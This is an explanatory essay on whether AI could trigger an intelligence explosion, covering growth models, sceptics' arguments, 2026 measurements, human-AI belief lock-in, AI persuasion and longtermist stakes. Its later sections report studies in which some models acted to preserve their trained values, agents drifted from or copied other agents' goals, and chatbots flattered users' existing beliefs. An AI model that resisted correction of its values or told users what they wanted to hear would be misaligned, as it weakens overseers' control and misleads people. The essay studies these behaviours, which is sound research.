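In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how fast AI research effort could grow. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. AI companies have been increasing the computing in their largest training runs about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result about threefold a year. Together these raise "effective" training compute more than tenfold a year. They assume that companies could use this gain to run ten times as many AI researchers of the same quality on the same chips. The computing available to run them also grows about 2.5-fold a year, so AI research effort would grow 25-fold a year. If it matched human effort one year, it would be 25 times as large the next.

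They describe this as about 600 times faster than the growth of human effort, because AI effort grows by 2,400% a year and human effort by 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of about 80, since AI effort doubles roughly every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect training runs to grow about another 10,000-fold before they hit limits such as the supply of electric power, probably within a decade. Even if AI never sped up its own development, they calculate that AI research effort could grow about 100 billion-fold over that decade. If it did, the growth could be around ten quadrillion-fold (10¹⁶).

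They put the chance of a self-sustaining software loop at roughly even. Most inventions that help their own inventors don't start one. The Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959 presumably saved Xerox's engineers some trips to the library and so helped them design the next photocopier, but the effect died out almost immediately. For the loop to keep going, each doubling of research effort must at least double the quality of the software; that is, λ must be at least β. Estimates from several kinds of software suggest that this condition usually holds.

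Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden modelled the software loop in more detail in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They simulated it many times, varying how much AI speeds up research at first, how quickly ideas get harder to find, and how far software can improve before reaching its limits. They estimated that such an explosion would have about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. The limits are the most speculative input, estimated by asking various people how much more efficient than a brain software could become. In a discussion of the paper, one of them agreed that the real uncertainty was much wider than the simulation reflected, and that a wider range would make dramatic explosions more likely.

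If software improvements alone stalled, hardware improvements might still sustain AI progress. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) consider what would happen if AI also designed better chips, and then if AI and robots built them too. They think each of these feedback loops could raise effective computing power by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. Loops that involve factories would start more slowly but could eventually become very fast.

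World output grows by about 3% a year. Economists usually call growth "explosive" if it is around ten times faster, which would double output in under three years. The basic argument for explosive growth is that companies can use more money to build more machines but not more workers, and this constraint would disappear if machines did all the work. Even without further technological progress, a set of robots that could build a copy of itself every year would double the economy every year until land, materials or energy ran short.

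The economists Trammell and Korinek found this result robust when they reviewed models of an economy in which AI can do essentially all work. Automating production alone would raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this increase but might not be enough to cause it. Wages could rise or fall, because workers' share of income would plummet while total income grew rapidly.

Other models combine the two kinds of feedback. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), progress in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, full automation of software research plus 5% automation elsewhere led within six years to a singularity, the point where the equations reach infinity. The simulation is therefore evidence that feedback could overcome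 diminishing returns, but not a forecast of the economy in year six.

### Reasons to expect less

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find, that any process improves only as fast as its slowest essential part, that hardware is approaching physical limits, and that huge increases in computing often bring small improvements in results. He thinks the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion is extraordinary and needs much better evidence than anyone has given.

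His best-known evidence on ideas comes from computer chips. Companies needed about 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling chip density in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled about twenty times over that period, so each doubling needed only about 15% more research effort than the one before. If every doubling had also doubled the number of researchers, effort would have grown much faster than difficulty. In the feedback model, with λ set to 1, the chip figures imply a β of about 0.2, which makes λ−β strongly positive. Diminishing returns of this size therefore wouldn't prevent an explosion if AI did all the research. But chip research also needs laboratories and factories, and these might prevent one because they don't automatically double when the number of researchers does.

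Thorstad's point about bottlenecks is much harder to answer. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) models AI's effect on research as depending on the share of research tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks slow the whole project. In the most restrictive case, a project needs every task, and nothing can make up for a missing one. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people still did the other 10%, projects would go at most ten times as fast, no matter how intelligent the AI was. At 99%, they would go at most a hundred times as fast. The speedup therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks, and we couldn't tell how hard those are from AI's performance on the others, even if it was brilliant.

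Some of those tasks are limited more by time than by thought. MacAskill said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he takes seriously the possibility of a thousand years of technological progress in a decade, but that an ideal trial of how childhood diet affects life expectancy would take about 70 years. New drugs would still have to go through human trials, even if AI invented thousands of them. Mathematics and computer science would speed up much more.

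Thorstad's remark about small results from huge increases in computing depends partly on how results are measured. Going from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models, took something like a ten-million-fold increase in effective computing, including improvements made after training. GPT-2 wrote grammatical nonsense, while GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about law and science. Someone could describe this as a small gain from seven orders of magnitude more computing or as one of the most important advances in the history of the field. We can infer very little from a million-fold rise in A about how different the world would be unless we know what the extra capability can do.

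The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated AI's effect on productivity in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He took about 20% of the work in the American economy to be exposed to AI, and expected companies to find it profitable to automate about 23% of that within ten years, at a cost saving of around 14%. Multiplying the three figures gives a productivity gain of roughly two thirds of 1% over the decade. This is a useful check on claims about the AI of 2024, but it's weak evidence about superintelligence, because it assumes AI can do only a small, fixed set of tasks and leaves out AI's effect on science. The calculation no longer applies if AI can do all work.

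The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more general reason for scepticism. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electric motors, because owners had to rebuild their plants around them and learn to organise work differently. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish progress in AI methods from turning those methods into useful products, which is slower, and from people and institutions adopting the products, which is slower still.

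Recent business data fit this picture. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Politics can also slow change. Local opposition helped cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

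However, an AI company can use AI in its own research without waiting for hospitals and car factories to reorganise. Its staff already know how to use the product, and most of their experiments don't need a regulator's approval. The analogy with electricity is therefore a better guide to how soon AI would transform ordinary life than to how soon a company could build superintelligence. This difference matters for the claim about lock-in because a company or government could gain decisive power while most of the economy had barely changed.

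### What the 2026 measurements show

Until recently, nobody had much data on whether AI was speeding up AI research. In a paper with eight other economists, Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures the capabilities of AI systems, includes a rough test for "self-sustaining acceleration". This means that AI progress would keep getting faster even if companies stopped adding people and computing power.

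The test multiplies three quantities:

- how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster;
- how much capability rises when algorithms improve;
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable.

The loop sustains itself if the product of the three quantities is greater than 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the first to 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set the second to 6.5, based on how scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rise with computing power. The third must then be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

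No one has directly measured how much each point of model capability raises engineers' productivity, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated it from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not conclusively found that AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and the researchers think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. The gain would have had to be about tenfold to reach 15% per point.

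This apparently clear negative result depends heavily on the inputs. The figure for algorithms comes from a 2024 study. A newer estimate in the same paper has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year, and using it without changing anything else lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of between 1.4-fold and twofold, and even twofold would come to only about 4% per point. In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and his co-author Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and write that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

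The gain per point is also probably rising. Going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did almost nothing for AI researchers, while going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did a lot. Researchers certainly use AI more than they did. An OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. He guesses that the steep rise in late July came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. But researchers could use much more AI without making discoveries much faster.

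Tests of AI systems doing AI research give mixed results. PostTrainBench measures how well they can improve an openly available language model. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the best score rose from 9.9% in September 2025 to 23.2% in March 2026 and 44.7% in August. The August score came from Locus, a system that adds software to Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 alone scored 34.1%, so around a quarter of Locus's score came from how people had set the model up.

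AI did much worse in a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster through 82 improvements, and METR estimated that each 1% of extra speed took them about 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve a version that people had already optimised heavily. The models made only small contributions. At human prices, $10,000 would buy a speed-up of about 4%.

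AI may be good at finding only the easy improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but gets only the low-hanging ones. A thousand such robots would clear the lower branches in minutes and leave the rest of the fruit. A better robot might reach higher, so the model doesn't imply that progress must stop, but it does imply that early gains can make people too optimistic about what comes next.

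Something similar could happen inside the feedback loop. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing, training would become only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI progress to come in growth spurts. Each spurt would end when a part of the process that hasn't improved becomes the bottleneck. They also think AI may improve much faster in fields where computers can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics, than at messier work. Companies could then have superhuman programs for designing algorithms and still lack superintelligence in the full sense.

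The strongest recent statement on the other side is GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, which 22 researchers published in September 2026. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The researchers write that an intelligence explosion could be "the most consequential technological development in history". Their main argument is that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, and automating their work could add the equivalent of millions more. They accept that limited hardware, tasks that are hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion, but they think preliminary evidence suggests that the feedback from AI improving AI could overcome these obstacles.

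They also cite Anthropic's report that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The rise is fast, but it doesn't imply that research has sped up much so far. If the 26% took no human time and everything else stayed the same, the research as a whole would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the remaining work, so the true figure may be higher. But by the same arithmetic as in Jones's model, most of the acceleration would come near the end, when AI went from doing 90% of the work to doing 99% or all of it. An intelligence explosion could therefore be close even if it has had little effect so far, and the current figures aren't enough to tell whether it is.

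### What speed changes

Speed affects how many chances people get to correct mistakes. Suppose a government needs six months to investigate a dangerous AI system and respond. In the first row of the feedback table, where λ−β is 0.2, AI capability initially rises by about 40% in that time. Once capability has risen a thousandfold, it more than quadruples in six months, and the government's findings are about systems that companies have already replaced. If λ−β is −0.2, the six-month rise at that stage is only about 10%.

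Mistakes would also be harder to contain if AI systems designed their own successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the methods companies use to monitor AI and shape its behaviour would then matter much more. An unnoticed flaw in one generation could affect how that generation designed the next.

The kind of explosion affects who ends up with power. An explosion in software alone could run on chips that one company already owns, so Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect it to concentrate power in a single company or country. An explosion that also needed better chips and more factories would involve many industries and countries, any of which could demand a share of the benefits or refuse to cooperate. Cunningham and colleagues share MacAskill's worry that fast progress would turn a small lead into a large one.

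MacAskill would prefer a slower transition. He told 80,000 Hours that economic growth of about 10% a year sounds good to him, because it would raise living standards quickly and countries such as China have already coped with it. He thinks that at 50% or 100% a year, people would have too much to deal with and too little time to think.

A slow transition could still settle the long-run future. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe needs AI to replace people in most jobs, which could take decades. A permanent constitution enforced by AI doesn't need an explosion either, if Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right that AGI would be enough. In the slowest row of the table, capability takes about a century to rise a million-fold, compared with seven years in the fastest. For a government that lasted a million years, those extra decades would equal less than 0.01%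 of its lifespan. But they would give the people alive at the time much longer to decide whether they wanted such a government and to stop anyone who tried to impose it.

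## Experiments on whether present AI systems entrench beliefs and keep their values

Extra decades would help only if people could still change their minds. Hundreds of millions of people talk to AI chatbots every week, and companies train new chatbots partly on what people write. If people and chatbots keep learning from each other, they could settle on the same opinions without anyone choosing them. A ruler who wanted AI to enforce a constitution would instead worry that the AI might not keep its values. Researchers have run experiments on both problems.

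### Counting the same belief twice

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that people and language models can talk each other into false beliefs. It uses "lock-in" for a belief that becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge. This definition is looser than Finnveden's and MacAskill's because the belief needn't last for millions of years.

In one mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person takes imperfect measurements and tells an AI system what they believe. The AI combines these beliefs and reports the result, which people then combine with their own measurements. The people and the AI each mistakenly treat the other's reports as independent evidence.

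Suppose Ann and Ben each measure the temperature of a lake. Ann gets 14 degrees and Ben gets 10, so the AI reports an average of 12, based on two measurements. Ann combines this with her own 14, giving the AI's figure twice the weight, and gets 12.7. She thinks she has three measurements, but there are only two, and she has counted hers twice. Ben does the same and gets 11.3. When they both report back, the AI still gets 12, but now reports that it is based on six measurements. If they continue without taking new measurements, the count rises to 14, then 30, and reaches 2,046 in the tenth round.

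New measurements wouldn't help much, because the weight of each measurement roughly doubles every round. A measurement from the first round will therefore always count about a thousand times as much as one from the eleventh.

Qiu and colleagues show that this happens when (N−1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. Here N−1 is the number of people, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each person's report, and λ₂ is the weight people give the AI's. A weight of 1 means accepting the other side's stated confidence in full. For Ann and Ben the product is 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, which explains the doubling. If each side gave the other half weight, the product would be 0.5, and the AI's confidence would level off at two measurements. With 100 people, weights just over 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. The group's combined belief is certain to converge on a false value above the threshold, and converges on the truth at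 or below it.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because "false" here means anything other than exactly right. If 100 people make independent errors and trust the AI fully, the value they settle on will typically be off by about a tenth of one person's usual error. The loop does more damage when the early evidence misleads everybody. Astronomers without telescopes had reasonable grounds for thinking that the Sun went round the Earth, and a loop like this could have stopped better evidence from ever changing that belief.

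Large groups also don't cross the threshold automatically, because people give each person's opinion less weight as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues point out that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private conversation with five friends. Their model leaves out fact-checking and anything an AI system learns independently of people, both of which would work against lock-in.

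Keeping track of where reports come from might also help. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes a simulation in which people repeat an AI system's claims back to it over three rounds. A method called LQET weakened this loop but didn't eliminate it, reducing the average number of repetitions from 5.4 to 4.5 with one model and from 5.0 to 4.3 with another.

### Simulated people and real chats

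Qiu and colleagues next tested the idea on opinions. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, play 100 people with views on a topic from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit debating forum. The same model played an expert that these people consulted, and the expert got its views from them. On all four topics, the simulated people ended up near one extreme. One topic was whether the Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring. The simulated people began in two camps, but after 200 rounds nearly all of them were at around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

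The instructions probably explain some of this. The simulated people were told that the expert knew the subject, that they must take an unambiguous stance, and that they mustn't call the issue complex. The expert was told to pick one of the existing beliefs.

Language models are also poor stand-ins for people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments on three topics. None of the models reproduced people's initial opinions, and none revised opinions as people did when it started from ones it had generated itself. Qiu and colleagues avoided part of this problem by starting from real Reddit posts, but after the first round their simulated people were updating beliefs that the model had written.

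Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. If the feedback loop exists, users' messages should cover a narrower range of ideas over time, and the narrowing should speed up whenever OpenAI switches to a version trained on newer human data.

To measure the range of ideas in the chats, Qiu and colleagues extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with specific ideas at the tips and broad subjects near the root. They concentrated on the 2.5% of concepts most concerned with morality, politics or religion. Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on the size of the smallest branch containing two concepts picked at random. It is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they're identical. In a tree of a million concepts, a set of chats would score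 0.5 if the smallest branch containing each pair held a thousand concepts.

Diversity fell over the year in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. The evidence about new versions is more consistent, because the trend turned downward at all three version switches in the data. Qiu and colleagues then looked at the most active 1% of users, controlling for date, language and other differences. Diversity fell after updates on all six measures they tried, but only two of the falls were statistically significant, and the fall on the main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07). On those two measures and the main one, each update lowered diversity by only 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations of the variation the analysis left unexplained, which is too little to notice in one person's chats.

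Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. The evidence also concerns what people discuss, which isn't the same as what they believe. A vicar who starts using ChatGPT only to write sermons will raise a narrower range of moral topics without changing any opinions. A year of data is also too little to show whether the lost diversity would come back.

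### Whether AI makes people think alike

Controlled experiments give stronger evidence that AI makes writing more alike. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several. In one, different people's essays were less diverse when they wrote with a language model. In another, ideas from AI made individual stories better but more similar to each other. A study of 880,000 texts found that AI made style more uniform while the core content stayed the same.

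Opinion matters more to the long-run future than style does. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) compares how 10,017 readers rated paragraphs that 1,501 people wrote with and without AI help. With AI, the writers' political opinions seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale, and the writers seemed 7.8 points more confident. The writers and their opinions also seemed more alike. The distortion was about the same size with Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, so choosing a different company's product wouldn't avoid it. The writers generally preferred the AI-assisted version and said it reflected their views.

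This experiment measured how writers came across, and their beliefs may not have changed. But people learn what their neighbours think partly by reading what they write, so a false impression of widespread confidence could still affect politics. The effect also depends on how people use the tool. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) reports that changing the prompt while keeping the same AI model could make students' essays more diverse instead of less.

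Chatbots could also entrench beliefs without making them more alike. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) considers a chatbot that answers with examples chosen to fit what the user already thinks. Suppose 60 of 100 people hold one theory and 40 hold another. If they reason well but don't realise how the chatbot picks its examples, everyone becomes more confident without getting closer to the truth, and the split stays at 60 to 40 on average.

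In an experiment by Batista and Griffiths, 557 people had to work out the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers were even, but people tend to guess something narrower, such as "add two each time". A chatbot that then offers 8, 10, 12 appears to confirm the guess. Only 5.9% of people who used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with its normal behaviour found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. Normal GPT-5.1 also raised people's confidence about as much as versions told to be agreeable.

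A guess about a number sequence is easier to abandon than a religious belief, and most participants finished in a few minutes. But the result shows a problem with using diversity to measure entrenchment, as Qiu and colleagues do, because a society could keep all its disagreements and still lose its ability to resolve them.

### Whether AI can change minds at scale

The best evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

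The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters shifted people's views by 8.3 points on average, and AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. Coaching from the same AI narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

AI was more persuasive than the coached debaters mainly because it said more. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect very well, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

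AI could also get people to act. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

The effects faded, though. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after the policy conversations, and 2,782 answered. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while that of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared. If the effect of AI on opinions kept fading at the same rate, it would halve roughly every four months and be about a hundredth of a point after three years.

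One conversation is therefore unlikely to change beliefs permanently, but people who talk to the same chatbot every day might have the effect renewed before it fades. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. They also worry that AI companies could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everybody had access to the same models. A company or government could use that power to protect its position, and its influence would then last as long as it controlled the AI.

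### Whether AI systems keep their values

An AI system's values can change through training, which alters its weights, or through the text it reads while working, which doesn't. Most experiments on training suggest that values are fairly resistant to change. *Value Drifts* (2025) follows Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models through the later stages of training. Training on example answers generally established the models' values, and further training on people's preferences between answers rarely changed them. In other experiments, some models acted to preserve their trained values.

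Models' stated positions are much less stable during a conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas and whether to help with unsafe requests, then had them debate another model for up to ten rounds. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. The figure for GPT-5 was 72.7% when the other model used information to try to persuade it. After a debate, both models also chose different actions about 40% of the time.

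These opinions were unusually easy to change. For the unsafe requests, Geng and colleagues chose cases where one model agreed to help and another refused. Neutral research on political topics changed GPT-5's stated position in only 1.7% of cases, but long political texts changed Grok 4's in 27.2%.

Ordinary conversation may have little effect on a model's values. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports that when GPT-4o played characters with assigned values, only 1.9% of the characters changed position on the stricter test. But that test compares each character's first two conversations with its whole history, so a character that abandoned its assigned values immediately would count as stable. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) found no general tendency for models to rate a claim as truer after seeing it repeatedly in a simulated news feed. Changing a model's views seems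 to take an argument or a lot of one-sided reading.

Values that come only from a prompt are weaker still. In *VALUEFLOW* (2026), a prompt made models more or less benevolent at the start of a conversation, and both effects faded towards neutral over 100 turns. *Model vs. User* (2026) describes models that express their own values strongly at first and then move towards the user's. However, *Drift No More?* (2025) found that drift levelled off, and that reminding a model of its goal lowered the level at which it settled.

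Long tasks better resemble the work of an AI system that runs part of a government. An early *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift tested AI agents over more than 100,000 tokens (small chunks of text). All of them drifted more when a long task required them to adapt or when something in it pushed them towards another goal. Newer models did better in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), mostly keeping to their goal in a simulated stock-trading job, even under pressure. But when they took over from a weaker agent and could read the record of what it had done, they often copied its drift, and only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted.

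### What would carry over to AGI

If someone argues GPT-5 out of a moral position, its weights stay the same, and the next user gets the original model unless the product has saved the conversation in its memory. Companies also replace their models every few months, so even a flaw in the weights may not last long.

The loop between people and AI is easier to undo than the name "lock-in" suggests. In the example of Ann, Ben and the AI, the AI treats its estimate after ten rounds as if it rested on 2,046 measurements. If both sides then give each other half weight, this false confidence halves every round. After eleven rounds it's worth about one measurement, and new evidence can again change the estimate. Qiu and colleagues have to assume that trust stays above the threshold when they extend their result to levels of trust that change over time.

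This kind of entrenchment could therefore end if a company stopped training its AI on users' opinions, or if a scandal made people trust chatbots less. For beliefs to stay fixed for a million years, somebody would have to keep preventing such changes, and no experiment on chatbots can show whether anyone would have the power to do that.

Double counting could still happen with AGI, because the arithmetic doesn't depend on how clever the AI is. But AGI could take its own measurements and might notice that people were repeating its claims, so it should be better at escaping the feedback loop on factual questions. No measurement can show whether a constitution is just, so the loop could last longer for values, where it would also do the most to determine the long-run future.

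The persuasion results probably apply to AGI better than the others do. AGI could write at least as much as today's models and just as quickly, and people would probably hear from it far more often, though they might learn to distrust it. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) notes that most studies of writing with AI put a person in charge and have AI make suggestions, whereas AI can increasingly do most of the work. If AGI wrote most of what people read, its effect on opinion could be much larger than these experiments suggest, and it could add to the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

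The experiments on models' values are the hardest to generalise from. Companies design chatbots to respond to what users tell them, while a government that wanted a permanent constitution would design its AI to resist persuasion. If the government failed, officials who reloaded the original AGI might find it as easy to sway as GPT-5, and whoever briefed it could largely choose its answer. Comparing several copies would reveal the problem, but not which copy was right about what the founders wanted.

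## How much of the future's value would depend on the outcome

If AI kept one constitution in force for a million years, this would matter little in the long run unless another constitution would have led to a better or worse future. The argument from lock-in therefore depends on the possible outcomes differing greatly in value. Philosophers' estimates of how much is at stake vary by many orders of magnitude.

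### Measuring how much an event settles

Let V be the value of the whole future and X the way some event turns out. The variance of V is a standard measure of how widely its possible values spread around their average. The share of the variance that the event settles is

1 − E[Var(V|X)] / Var(V)

where Var(V|X) is the variance that remains once we know X, and E is the average over the ways the event could turn out. The share is 0 if knowing X wouldn't help us predict the value of the future, and 1 if it would remove all doubt.

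Suppose the future will be either good (V = 1) or bad (V = 0), with even odds. The variance of V is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Two equally matched groups then compete to build superintelligence, and the chance of a good future becomes 90% if one wins and 10% if the other does. Either way, the variance falls to 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the outcome of the contest accounts for 64% of the original variance. If the chance becomes 79% or 21% instead, the outcome accounts for about a third. In cases like this, the share is the square of the gap between the two probabilities, so halving the gap cuts the share to a quarter of its size.

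The formula uses an average because some outcomes can make the future less certain. Suppose a good future has a 90% chance, and an event has an 80% chance of making it certain and a 20% chance of lowering its probability to 50%. If the probability falls to 50%, the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.25. But the average variance across the two outcomes is 0.05, so the event settles 44% of the original variance.

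In his Forethought essay on persistent path-dependence, MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value to fall by about a third this century, from all causes. The variance of a coin flip falls by the same proportion if a fair coin is replaced with one that lands heads 79% or 21% of the time.

The average reductions in variance from successive events add up to the original variance in the future's value. No later event could therefore match one that removed more than half of it, but if an event removed only a third, a later one could remove up to the remaining two-thirds, twice as much.

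This measure's weakness is that it depends heavily on extreme futures. If the example with even odds also included a 1-in-1,000 chance of a future a thousand times as good as the good one, an event that decided for certain between the ordinary good and bad futures would settle only about one part in 4,000 of the variance. Nearly all the rest would come from whether the extraordinary future happened. Estimating how much superintelligence would settle therefore requires a view about how good the best futures could be.

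### Astronomical stakes

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many people could live on the resources an expanding civilisation could reach, which he later called humanity's "cosmic endowment". He counted only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which he assumed has about 10¹³ stars. Computers built around each star could perform perhaps 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes perhaps 10¹⁷, so about 10³⁸ people could live there at once as software. If only biological people are possible, and each star supports ten billion of them, the number falls to 10²³. Even then, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second that settling the supercluster is delayed.

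Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years wastes less than 1% of what they offer. Cutting existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanently and drastically losing civilisation's potential) by one percentage point would therefore be worth more than avoiding that delay. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now often use Bostrom's title for the loss from never expanding into space, or from expanding badly, and "astronomical stakes" would be a better term for that loss.

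The stakes are the same for any event that could permanently decide what happens to those stars, so they are no reason to rank superintelligence above an asteroid that could end civilisation. But they make permanent effects matter far more than temporary ones. If the future is as large as Bostrom thinks, an event that made it permanently 1% better would matter more than the Industrial Revolution would if its effects faded within ten thousand years.

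### Whether the effects wash out

Sceptics reply that the effects of present actions will fade, or "wash out", long before anyone reaches those stars. Many of them make an exception for extinction, because it is permanent.

If an effect fades at a constant rate r a year, its total over all time is its initial yearly size divided by r. Suppose an invention doubles the world's welfare, but its effect fades by 1% a year. In total, it adds 100 years' worth of today's welfare. A treaty that improves welfare by only 1%, but whose effect fades by one part in a million a year, adds 10,000 years' worth. The effects that historians can measure seem to fade at rates much closer to the invention's than to the treaty's. An effect that halved every 500 years would add up to about 720 times its initial yearly size.

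Tarsney points out in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that a decision makes a lasting difference only if both its outcome and the alternative would last. If a country abolishes torture forever, but would otherwise have abolished it 30 years later, the decision makes a difference for only 30 years. Lock-in would make both last, because a world that enforced a constitution would keep whichever one it had chosen.

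Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the very long-run future. To test it, Tarsney compares two ways of spending a million dollars. Spending it on public health programmes in poor countries would save about 333 lives, which he counts as 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it on research to prevent pandemics would very slightly raise the chance that civilisation survives the next thousand years.

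He chooses most of his numbers to be unfavorable to longtermism. He supposes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for a thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that work, so spending it on research raises the chance by 2 in 100 trillion.

The benefit lasts until what Tarsney calls an exogenous nullifying event, after which it no longer matters whether civilisation survived those thousand years. For example, a later war might destroy the civilisation that the research saved. Or if humans had died out, another species might have evolved and built a civilisation in their place.

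In his first model, people never leave the solar system, and civilisation produces six billion years of healthy life every year. The research is worth 0.00012 years of healthy life per year, so its benefit has to last about 83 million years to match the public health programmes. In the second model, people start settling other stars in a thousand years, spreading at a tenth of the speed of light, and the average star supports 300 million people. The research is then worth more than the programmes if nullifying events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years.

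| Average time between nullifying events | Value of the research if people stay near Earth (public health = 1) | Value if they settle other stars (public health = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 years | 0.000012 | 0.00034 |
| 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 million years | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 100 million years | 1.2 | 450 billion |

The last column rises so fast because the volume of space that people can reach grows with the cube of time. Until it runs out of dense regions of stars, a civilisation that lasts ten times as long can reach up to a thousand times as many stars. Combined with the tenfold longer lifespan, this can raise the value of saving it 10,000-fold.

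Tarsney thinks nobody can be certain enough of the pessimistic rows to ignore the others. Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, a 1-in-1,000 chance that nullifying events will happen at most once every million years. The research is then worth at least 47 times as much as the public health programmes, but nearly all of its value comes from a one-in-a-million possibility.

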